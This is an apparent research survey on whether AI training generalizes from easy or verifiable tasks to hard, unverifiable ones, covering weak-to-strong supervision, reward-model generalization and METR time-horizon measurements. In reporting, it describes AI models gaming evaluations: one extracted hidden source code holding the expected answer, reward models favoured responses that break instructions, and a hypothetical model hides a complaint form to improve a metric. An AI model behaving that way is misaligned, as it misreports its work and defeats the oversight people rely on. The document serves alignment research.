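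Studies also differ in how they measure a failure to transfer. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), on deductive reasoning, uses the drop in accuracy from the difficulties in training to higher ones. But it also finds that even untrained models generally do worse as difficulty rises. If a student scores 80% on easy problems and 50% on hard ones, and a student trained on hard problems would score only 52% on the hard ones, almost everything has transferred despite the 30-point drop. Hase and colleagues do compare against models trained on hard tasks, but this requires labels for those tasks.

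### Supervisors outside their own field

The supervisor in these experiments is always reliable on the easy tasks. Jeon and colleagues studied what happens when the supervisor labels unfamiliar data. Averaged over two set-ups, the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 image alterations. In one set-up, the supervisor was an existing image classifier, and the student did worse on 6 alterations, in most cases by a very small margin. In the other, they retrained the classifier's final layer five times from different random starting points, and the student did worse on 14. The failure occurred in both set-ups, but how often it happens depends on details of the supervisor.

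They also tested real changes of setting, using wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue images from new hospitals and satellite images from different years. On these, ordinary weak-to-strong training recovered an average of 1.8% of the performance gap, compared with 61% when supervisor and student used the same kind of ordinary photographs.

Their remedy, RAVEN, combines several supervisors and gives them equal weight at first. Training then alternates between updating the student's answers and updating the supervisors' weights. A supervisor gains weight if its labels match the student's current answers.

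With three supervisors, RAVEN reached an average PGR of 16.1% on the three image tasks, compared with 10.4% from averaging the supervisors' labels. The researchers describe this as a 55% improvement. The student's accuracy rose from 49.7% to 51.5%, while a student trained on the right labels reached 81.2%. On the altered photographs, RAVEN reduced failures in the second set-up from 14 to 2, but it recovered less than 5% of the gap for 14 of the other 17 alterations.

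The gains were larger on some text tasks. When supervisors trained to judge how helpful replies are then judged how harmless they are, the PGR rose from 41% with simple averaging to 59% with RAVEN. But when supervisors trained on Indian medical exam questions labelled American ones, a 70-billion-parameter student reached 27.7% accuracy with RAVEN, compared with 27.6% from ordinary training with one supervisor. With correct labels, it would have reached 36.4%.

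To use RAVEN, the laboratory would need several reviewers to label the unfamiliar work, and it would need to set some of that work aside for choosing the training settings. In most of the experiments the supervisors differed only in their random starting points, and Jeon and colleagues say it is unclear whether that captures the diversity of human experts. Their explanation of why RAVEN finds the best supervisor assumes that the group usually agrees with its best member. If two of three reviewers know nothing about encryption and approve a patch that uses predictable random numbers, the student may learn to trust them over the one who objects.

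### Whether a model knows which questions it can answer

A student could also ignore its supervisor's labels on questions it can already answer. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter student to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. They trained it on its own answer where the estimate was above 80%, and otherwise on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor, the PGR on a science dataset was 71%, compared with 59% for the confidence method of Burns and colleagues. On two reading datasets it was 41% compared with 33%, and 45% compared with 21%.

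Training the model to estimate whether it knows something requires questions with known answers, because the researchers must mark each of its answers right or wrong. They used school science questions from ARC for this and then applied the estimate to other datasets. The approach therefore depends on whether a model's knowledge of its own limits carries over from questions people can mark to questions they cannot.

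Lang, Huang and Li measured this with the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher estimate to a question it can answer than to one it can't. Random estimates would score 50%.

| Questions | Estimate learned on the same dataset | Estimate learned on ARC only |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 92% | 89% |
| BoolQ (reading, yes/no) | 85% | 79% |
| CosmosQA (reading and common sense) | 88% | 80% |
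| Winogrande (common sense) | 73% | 64% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 69% | 48% |

The paper concludes that the estimate generalizes across tasks and difficulties, and it does on the first three datasets. But Winogrande and GSM8K are the two hardest for the model, and on GSM8K the transferred estimate is slightly worse than guessing. GSM8K differs from ARC in both subject and difficulty, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the failure.

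The laboratory would face the same problem with the 50 encryption patches. If the student's confidence on them is no better than chance, it will sometimes train on its own wrong answers and discard correct labels.

### What counts as hard, and how wide the gaps are

The studies use the word "hard" for different things:

| Study | Measure of difficulty | Easy side | Hard side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues, widest gap | School grade | Third-grade science | College science and mathematics |
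| Hase and colleagues, GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps |
| Sun and colleagues | Level within MATH | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
| *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* | Which questions models get wrong | Lower of ten bins | Higher of ten bins |
| *Rethinking RL Evaluation* | Problem level | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
| Lang, Huang and Li | The model's own accuracy | School science | Common sense and word problems |

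Hase and colleagues found that their seven measures of difficulty correlate only weakly. A long question can be easy, and an eighth-grade question can take a single step. A student that handles one kind of difficulty may fail on another, and length in particular needs to be tested separately.

Most of the gaps are also small compared with the one the laboratory cares about. GSM8K's hardest problems are still school mathematics, and even the gap from third grade to college ends at questions that people can label fairly well. Hase and colleagues cite estimates that experts are right on about 90% of the questions in datasets like MMLU and at most 72% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, a harder set. Both error rates exceed the 5% the laboratory allows for an expert working alone, so these questions imitate uncheckable tasks reasonably well. But Hase and colleagues warn that their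 results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions, where almost no amount of effort produces a reliable label.

The models may also have seen some of the test questions during pretraining. Hase and colleagues could not rule this out for the models they used. The same doubt applies to MATH, which was public before the researchers built their models. It is less of a concern for Jeon and colleagues' image tests, because their student model had learned from images without labels.

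The laboratory could repeat these experiments on its own work by training a student on the easiest of its 600 checked pieces, testing it on the hardest, and measuring how fast accuracy falls as the gap in difficulty widens. To extend that trend to the 400 unchecked pieces, it would have to place them on the same scale of difficulty. It could estimate their difficulty by counting the words in each request or asking a specialist how hard it looks. But item response theory and the loss, which track difficulty for a model more directly, both require the right answers.

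## Experiments that train in verifiable domains and test in open-ended ones

Most questions in the easy-to-hard experiments had one right answer, which a program could compare with the student's. But in much of the laboratory's unchecked work, such as planning experiments, several answers can be good and experts can disagree about which is best, so no program can score them. The laboratory would like training on work that a program can score, such as patches with tests, to improve its model's experiment plans too.

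### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues sort research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy, using Leike's terms. Proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment is crisp, while deciding what a research paper implies is fuzzy, and reasonable experts may disagree. Leike's other examples of fuzzy tasks include judging which of two replies is less offensive, or whether an AI agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions.

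People judge some fuzzy tasks well, as with the photograph of a bus, and Bowkis and colleagues count writing among these easy-to-supervise tasks. On hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, people tend to make the same mistakes in judgment.

Shared mistakes are worse than random ones because a vote cannot remove them. If five reviewers each misjudge 30% of the experiment plans independently, their majority vote is wrong on only about 16%. If they all misjudge the same 30% because they share a mistaken idea of what a good plan looks like, the vote is also wrong on 30%, and adding more reviewers with the same idea does not help.

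Work that is easy to check can also involve decisions that are hard to check. An agent that tests another model for bad behaviour produces code that runs and results that anyone can count, but it also has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situations and how to interpret what happens. Some of the laboratory's 600 checked pieces of work may include choices like these that no reviewer examined.

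### The case for training on ever more verifiable tasks

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects training on verifiable tasks to carry over to unverifiable ones. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he supported this by comparing reinforcement learning today with pretraining several years ago. GPT-1 learned from a narrow set of literary texts and was poor at predicting other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to do things nobody had trained it for, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices in roughly the right pattern.

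Amodei says reinforcement learning started with mathematics contests, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks. In his account, developers add tasks to make the model generalize, and do not need to cover every skill. When Patel objected that the emphasis on verification suggested a lack of faith in such generalization, Amodei answered: "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't."

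Dario Amodei was less sure that the carryover from verifiable tasks would be complete. He put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. His one fundamental doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. In the bad case, he said, models do all the verifiable tasks and only some of the others. His training recipe combines verifiable tasks with subjective rewards such as human feedback. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* mostly agrees with him, but adds that models do less well outside the kinds of task they trained on.

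Researchers must judge a model's output on an unverifiable task before they can report that training on verifiable tasks carried over to it, so these experiments cover only tasks that somebody can judge.

### True tasks and training proxies

Bowkis and colleagues make a similar objection, using writing as their example. Models write well, but people can give reliable feedback on writing, and developers train on that feedback or on the model's criticism of its own drafts. That training explains their skill better than practice at mathematics or code does. Developers cannot use the same method for hard-to-supervise tasks, because people's feedback on those tasks is unreliable.

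A developer could instead deliberately train a model on a related task (the *training proxy*) that is easier to train for than the task the developer wants it to do (the *true task*). In the paper's example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Skill at the proxy might carry over to the true task, because a model that predicts those results well may have learned what makes models lie. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model learns to predict bad measurements.

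Training on a proxy works only if three things are true:

- Models that do well on the proxy also do well on the true task.
- That link survives the move from training to real use.
- The model's performance survives the same move.

Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the move to real use, because developers can keep training the model on data from deployment. But further training on the proxy cannot create a link to the true task if none existed.

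Suppose a laboratory trains two students to predict the results of 200 past honesty tests, and both get 180 right. One has learned when models lie, while the other has learned what the people who wrote these tests usually find. The laboratory then asks each student to design a new test. The second student's design resembles the old ones and misses the same lies. The laboratory would have to judge the designs to discover this, but it used prediction as a proxy because it cannot judge them.

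The paper proposes two solutions. Researchers could understand generalization well enough to predict it from the proxy alone, or they could get better at judging the true task, for instance by splitting it into parts that people can check with AI help. If the second solution worked, the laboratory could train on those judgments directly and would use the proxy only to make training cheaper.

### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

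Researchers can test Amodei's claim on fuzzy tasks that somebody can judge. One difficulty is that developers usually change both the prompts (the requests the model practises on) and the reward. They train on mathematics with a program that checks answers, and on conversation with a reward model that has learned human preferences. If the two kinds of training have different effects, either change could be the cause.

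*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the training prompts and the source of the reward separately. Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters that had not yet learned to follow instructions, and used 5,000 prompts and the same training method. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions in many subjects (mostly scientific and technical), ordinary chat requests, or a mixture. For mathematics and web questions, the reward came either from a verifier, which compares the final answer with a reference answer, or from a reward model, which never sees a reference answer.

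Every model was tested on both kinds of task. The checkable tasks were MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The open-ended tasks were the requests in AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where another language model compares each reply with a baseline model's. The score is the percentage of comparisons won, adjusted for reply length on AlpacaEval 2.

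| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
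| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The mathematics scores are nearly the same in every trained run. Even the model trained only on chat, without reference answers, scored within a point of the one trained on mathematics with a verifier. It did worse on the AIME, a harder contest, scoring 11.7% compared with 14.3%. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correct reasoning.

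When training on mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with a reward model raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, an open-ended benchmark, by 4.4 points. The same change raised it by 12.7 points when training on web questions. Keeping the reward model and switching the training prompts from mathematics to chat raised it by 26.9 points. The table has no result for a verifier with chat prompts, because a verifier needs a reference answer and chat requests have none.

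Training on verifiable tasks partly carried over to chat. On AlpacaEval 2, practice on mathematics with a verifier produced 45% of the gain that chat practice produced (25.6 of 56.9 points), and on Arena-Hard it produced 71%. The base model's unfamiliarity with chat probably doesn't explain this, because a model trained to imitate 5,000 chat conversations scored only 2.6 on AlpacaEval 2, below the base model.

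Training on more verifiable data did not close the gap. General-Reasoner, an existing model of the same size, was trained with a verifier on 230,000 web questions, 46 times as many, and scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2, less than the 35.1 in the table. This counts against the idea that breadth alone is enough, although those questions cover a narrower range of tasks than Amodei has in mind.

Further training on verifiable tasks could also undo some of the gain. When Yin and colleagues trained the chat-trained model on mathematics with a verifier, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. When they used web questions instead, the score barely changed.

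The main pattern held up in several checks:

- With an 8-billion-parameter model, mathematics with a verifier reached 35.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and chat with the reward model reached 63.6.
- Two smaller reward models gave chat scores of about 54, still far above any verifier run.
- A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave 8.9 to mathematics with a verifier and 21.9 to chat with the reward model. The order was the same, but the gap shrank from 31 points to 13.
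- Chat training made replies longer, but the advantage remained on Arena-Hard after an adjustment for length and formatting (77.0 compared with 62.8).

### Why a chat win rate says little about experiment plans

Judges can score the open-ended tasks in this experiment. Everyday chat requests, like writing, are easy to supervise. Human preferences about them are reliable enough to train a reward model, and a second judge largely agrees with another language model's comparisons of replies. The laboratory has no such judgments of its 400 unchecked pieces, so for those pieces it can't use the training that worked best, a reward model on open-ended prompts, in the same form.

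The laboratory could still hope that practice on its 600 checked pieces would partly carry over, as training did in the verifier runs. But it cannot assume that 45%, or any other share, would carry over to a different kind of work, because the share differed by 26 points even between the two chat benchmarks.

A win rate also measures what the judge prefers. The reward model and both judges are language models, and they may share biases, such as favoring confident answers. The adjustment for length and formatting does not remove these biases, and nobody checked whether the preferred replies were true. If chat training had taught the model to make errors that judges overlook, its win rate would not have fallen.

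The runs were also small, with short exchanges and no extended reasoning. Yin and colleagues left long agent tasks to future work. The experiment may measure how well training draws out abilities the model already had, since most of the mathematics gain came with the first 1,000 chat prompts. AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising, from 34.8 with 1,000 prompts to 61.2 with 5,000, though the larger sets also involved more training steps.

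### What reward models learn instead of instruction-following

The laboratory could train a reward model on the 600 pieces that its reviewers have judged and use it to score the other 400. The question then is whether the reward model generalizes, rather than whether the student does. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, using reward models that compare two responses to an instruction and pick the one that follows it better.

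"Generalization Analogies" uses 69 shifts between tasks that people can judge as stand-ins for the shift to tasks that they can't, an approach the paper compares to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel. Each shift trains a reward model on one set of examples and tests it on another. In six of the eight categories of shift, the test examples look very different from the training data because they change the subject, difficulty, quality of the responses, language, context or similarity to internet text. The other two categories are designed to mislead the reward model. One uses cues that usually go with good responses but don't in the test, and the other uses responses that a typical person might give although the instruction forbids them.

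Results on the first six categories were often good. A 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model, learned to judge answers to Python programming problems and then judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This result alone might suggest that the model had learned the general idea of following instructions.

One trap, in simplified form, asks for the name of an animal that barks and tells the model not to answer in capitals, even though capitals would earn it $100. On tests like this, reward models often preferred the response that would earn the money. They also favoured accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and answers that repeated common misconceptions. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to prefer responses resembling personas in internet text, such as a helpful and agreeable person.

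To see how close the trained model's choices were to its habits before training, the researchers compared them with a rule that always picks whichever response is more predictable to the untrained model. Across the tests, the trained model agreed with this rule 70% of the time, more often than it was right (66%). The evidence on why they agree is weak. If the model had learned from its training examples to use predictability as a cue, it should have followed the rule more closely after training on examples where the rule worked well, but it did so only slightly.

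Larger models improved on the six categories of very different-looking tests, but on average they did not improve on the traps. Their mistakes also overlapped more with those of the predictability rule. So a laboratory that looked only at the scores that rose with each new model would be misled.

Clymer and colleagues then collected 15 of the most difficult shifts into a benchmark and tried seven training methods. The best one reads the judgment from a direction in the model's internal activations. Even that method performed near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts.

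Smaller models' accuracy closely tracked a larger model's, which is more encouraging for Bowkis and colleagues' hope of predicting generalization. Across the 69 shifts, the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy correlated at 0.90 with a 7-billion-parameter model's and at 0.95 with a 13-billion-parameter model's. A laboratory might therefore test a shift on a small model first. However, all the models were within a factor of ten in size, and the researchers had the right answers for every shift.

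They also note that a model could do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgment, so a method that works on those tasks may fail on ones that humans can't judge well. They add that a student may learn to exploit a reward model's errors, so it is not enough for the reward model to be right on average.

Yin and colleagues later tested a reward model outside conversation. On mathematics prompts, training with it raised scores by 7.2 points on MATH500, compared with 8.2 for the verifier, and by 0.1 points on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, compared with 2.6. Training on chat prompts with the same reward model raised the OlympiadBench score by 4.9 points, so its weakness as a judge of hard mathematics does not fully explain the 0.1-point gain. The reward model also learned from a large collection of human preferences, which may have included mathematics. The GENIES tests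 are better evidence on transfer because they control what the judge has seen, although their models are now old.

### Carlsmith's ranking of research

The laboratory's plans for experiments are closer to research than to chat. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ranks research by how well people can evaluate it.

Research is easiest to evaluate when it has a number to improve, such as a model's error in predicting internet text. Much work on making AI more capable is like this, and so is some safety research, such as work to reduce how often a model cheats on tests. Ordinary empirical science is harder to evaluate because people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a good record here, thanks to experiments and formal methods such as mathematical proof. Evaluation is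 harder in fields with less access to these tools, such as economics, where researchers often cannot run controlled experiments.

Conceptual research, where people can only think and argue, is the hardest kind. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, in which disagreements last. He excludes Einstein's theory of relativity because, although very abstract, it made predictions that people could test. In safety research, the category includes proposing threat models and deciding on an overall strategy. Leike made a similar distinction earlier, telling Daniel Filan (2023) in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that some safety work resembles ordinary machine learning engineering, while other work consists of big questions such as which experiments to run.

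Carlsmith calls his picture highly simplified and lists reasons why conceptual work might be easier to automate than the ranking suggests. Conceptual work does not have to wait for experiments, and he finds current models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. He proposes to automate empirical safety research first, then use it to test methods for judging conceptual work, including studies of how models generalize. He also expects companies to work hard on evaluating AI research in fields such as biology, and the methods they develop might help safety research, though they may come too late.

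Bowkis and colleagues accept much of this plan as a starting point but argue that the two kinds of research are hard to separate. Somebody has to combine the empirical results into a verdict on whether the next model is safe, and that is a fuzzy task. If ten papers independently support the verdict and each has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they all depend on one assumption with a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. A reviewer who misses the shared assumption will be far too confident, even if every paper reports its own results correctly.

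Carlsmith agrees that this last step is partly conceptual. He is cautiously optimistic that, for an AI system that matches top human researchers, people can do most of it without much AI help. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of the judging people will still do when AI agents produce most of the evidence. In the later stage that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, agents also put together the verdict, and people review it much as a funding body reviews work it has funded.

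Neither the chat benchmarks nor the GENIES shifts include judgments of that kind. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a closer test, in which researchers train models on several proxies and then score them on research problems that others solved after the models' knowledge cutoff. Weaker, older models have earlier cutoffs, so using them would provide more solved problems. This test could show which proxies help with ordinary empirical research. It would be much harder to run for conceptual research because, as Carlsmith notes, the right answers are less accessible and people agree less about which work is good.

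## Measurements of length: short tasks people check and long ones they do not

The training experiments described so far mostly used work that takes a person minutes, such as a chat reply or a mathematics problem. Some of the laboratory's unchecked projects take weeks. A project can be long because it takes a long time to do, because its output takes a long time to check, or because its consequences take a long time to appear. These lengths often differ for the same task:

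| Task | Time to do | Time to check | Wait for consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the lost combination of a safe | Hours | Seconds | None |
| Change one timeout setting in a payment system | A minute | Days of load testing | Until the next holiday rush |
| Choose where to plant an avenue of oaks | An afternoon | An hour | Decades |
| Translate a novel | Months | Weeks | Weeks after publication |

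A month-long rewrite of a program in another language can be labeled correct or incorrect in minutes if the old version came with complete tests. Labels take longer when the check itself is slow or when the consequences take time to appear. A forester can check the spacing and soil for oaks in an hour, but only because people have watched older trees grow. Without that experience, she would have to wait to see how the oaks grew. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

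### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of length is how long a task takes to do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates an AI agent's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which the agent should succeed half the time. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours.

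METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours. The agent then attempts each task six times, a program scores the attempts, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success p from the task's length t:

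ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂ t

Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by b. The log-odds are zero at the 50% horizon and ln 4, or about 1.39, at the 80% horizon. If b is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is two hours, the 80% horizon is 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter, or about 24 minutes.

When a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, its chance of success on a particular two-hour task can still be far from 50%. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR requires a long task to be one coherent piece of work. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system,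 where each fix reveals a new problem.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In early 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

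*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

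### Why the measurement thins out at the long end

The task suite used for the figures up to September 2026 contains few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged it from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

Measured human times are also scarce for these tasks. According to the blog emptysqua.re's review of METR's paper, METR counted a person's attempt as a failure if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or took more than eight hours, so no successful time could exceed eight hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who tested the task for faults.

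In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gives two reasons not to take the 12-hour figure literally. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the model succeeds on so much of the suite that few tasks are left for finding where it begins to fail.

Uncertainty in the human times affects the horizons much more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would put a 12-hour horizon between about 5 and 28 hours. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a person who gave up after six hours would have needed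 longer than that. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, since multiplying all the horizons by the same number does not change how fast they grow. It could change more if METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

The results also depend on how METR scores cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR (2026) reports a higher rate of detected cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Suppose a model passes 18 of the 31 longest tasks and cheats on six of those 18. Its success rate is 58% if METR counts the six as successes, 39% if it counts them as failures, and 48% if it excludes them. METR says its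 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on this choice.

### Errors over many steps

If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task, its chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ:

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 74% |

The two agents' success rates differ by nine points on the short task and 69 points on the long one. The agent that makes a tenth as many errors has an even chance of success on a task of about 693 steps, compared with 69 for the other.

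This makes it hard to predict success on long tasks from success on short ones. Suppose the laboratory tests a model on 200 ten-step tasks and it passes 196. Its true success rate could plausibly be from 95% to 99%. A 300-step task is 30 of these in a row, so the predicted success rate runs from 21% to 74%.

The calculation assumes that every step is equally risky and that errors are independent. Real errors tend to cluster in certain tasks. If half of all 300-step tasks have a reliability of 0.9999 per step and the other half 0.99, the agent completes 51% of them. Using the average reliability of 0.99495 for every step would give 22%.

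It also assumes that the agent cannot repair a mistake. Suppose the agent gets 99% of steps right and fixes half of its errors before they do damage. It then makes a fatal error once in 200 steps, and its chance of finishing 300 steps rises from 5% to 22%. If it fixes nine errors in ten, the chance is 74%, the same as for an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right and repairs nothing. METR's original paper attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

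An agent has to notice an error before it can repair it, and noticing is a form of checking. If it can run tests after every change, it has a good chance of noticing a bad line of code, but the tests don't help it notice a wrong assumption about what the customer wanted. Every later step may build on that assumption.

### From short training examples to long ones

Researchers have also studied length on its own, using transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. In the older experiments, they trained small transformers to add numbers of a few digits and tested them on longer numbers. The networks often added numbers of the trained lengths almost perfectly but failed on slightly longer ones, although the rule for carrying digits is the same at every length. A network can fit short sums with a rule tied to fixed digit positions, and that rule fails when the numbers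 have more digits.

Later experimenters got much further by having the network write out intermediate steps, by marking which digits belong together, or by training it on its own answers to slightly longer sums. With the last method, errors in the answers can build up from one length to the next. Addition is also a favourable case, because a month-long software project needs skills that no one-day patch requires.

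### Long computer work in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 computer workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to read a tutorial, find the amounts on messy receipts, trace orders through email and bank records, recover employee details from an old report, react to a new email that arrives during the work, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

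Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a version of the original benchmark. On the new one it completed 20.6% of the tasks, the best result of the agents tested. Tasks on the new benchmark have an average of 27 checkpoints that earn partial credit, and it earned 54.8% of the credit available. Completion fell toward zero on the longest workflows, but partial scores stayed high.

The agent's errors are far from independent. If it passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would complete fewer than one task in ten million, but it completed 20.6% of them. Its errors must be concentrated in some tasks, or in some checkpoints that most tasks contain. If a single error makes a task fail, a 20.6% completion rate over about 300 steps corresponds to a reliability of 99.5% per step, so a reviewer who sampled single steps would find almost nothing wrong.

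The researchers say that agents rarely failed at clicking or coding. Instead, the agents lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived halfway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final verification. They spent less than 7% of their budget finding and fixing their own errors. Agents have little chance to forget a constraint during a short task, so training on short tasks may do little to prevent this kind of forgetting.

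However, the comparison doesn't isolate length, because the new tasks also involve more applications, more hidden information and a changing environment. Every task also has a checker, so the benchmark covers long work only where somebody has made it checkable.

### Passing the tests and passing review

METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a brief summary article, says that human maintainers rejected half of the code contributions that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software repairs, because the code was poor or broke project conventions. If an agent were trained on the test results alone, those contributions would count as successes.

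The gap also appears in work without automatic tests. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the institute's standard for an employee. In both cases, experts judged work in their own field, and such experts are in limited supply.

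The benchmark builders' procedures show how much human time it can take to review long work. XLANG Lab had two people independently complete each workflow before accepting its scoring rules. For a task of median length, this takes about three hours of work before anyone fixes a fault. They also had to look for ways to earn credit without doing the task. For example, if the evaluator for a walking route checked only the places the route passes through, an agent could earn credit for a driving route.

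To save time, METR reads only some of the roughly 1,000 attempts in an evaluation. It flags suspicious attempts automatically and manually, and several people then check those. An attempt that cheats without being flagged can still pass. The attempts could in theory finish in a day, but with restarts and repairs to faulty tasks, the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

Suppose the laboratory has ten reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week checking, and that checking a project takes a quarter as long as doing it. A 40-hour project needs 10 hours of review, so the reviewers can check 30 projects a week. An agent that finishes each project in eight hours and runs day and night produces 21 a week, so two agents would produce 42. The reviewers may be well able to judge any one project, but they could not judge all 42. They could check a random 30 and extend the result to the rest,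 provided the agents do not behave differently on the projects they skip.

### What a model learns to aim for on short tasks

A model that can do long tasks may still pursue the wrong aim on them. Soon after GPT-3 appeared, the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo debated what a model would learn to aim for if its training feedback always came quickly.

Ngo expected that training models on real consequences that take months or years to appear would be too expensive. Developers would instead train models to reason well on short tasks and hope the skill transferred to long ones. He argued that a narrow aim would not transfer along with the skill, because the long version of a task is usually a different task. For example, reducing reported crime over ten minutes has little in common with reducing it over ten years. A general motivation to follow instructions could transfer,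 and it would not favour results that are easy to measure.

Christiano replied that a model learning to "follow instructions" might learn to do what the person asked, or to do whatever the person would rate highly. On a short task the two rarely differ. But if a company asks a model to cut customer complaints over the next year, the model could fix the faults customers complain about or make the complaint form hard to find, and both would improve the figure that managers see. Christiano argued that the difference between short and long tasks gives no reason to expect one aim over the other, since both are equally unfamiliar on long tasks.

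They also disagreed about how much it would help to check models after training. Developers can spend far more on evaluating one deployed system than on each training example, and they can watch it for a year. Ngo thought a model that had never trained on those evaluations would be unlikely to game them. Christiano answered that developers will still select for good scores on them, because they will try several training methods and keep the one that scores best. Ngo thought this selection would be weak because each trial takes so long.

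Christiano was fairly optimistic about capability over long periods. Training that works from one second to one month has covered about six powers of ten, and going from a month to two years adds only about one more. He also thought developers could collect some 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans, though he gave about even odds that long-run consequences are too expensive to train on.

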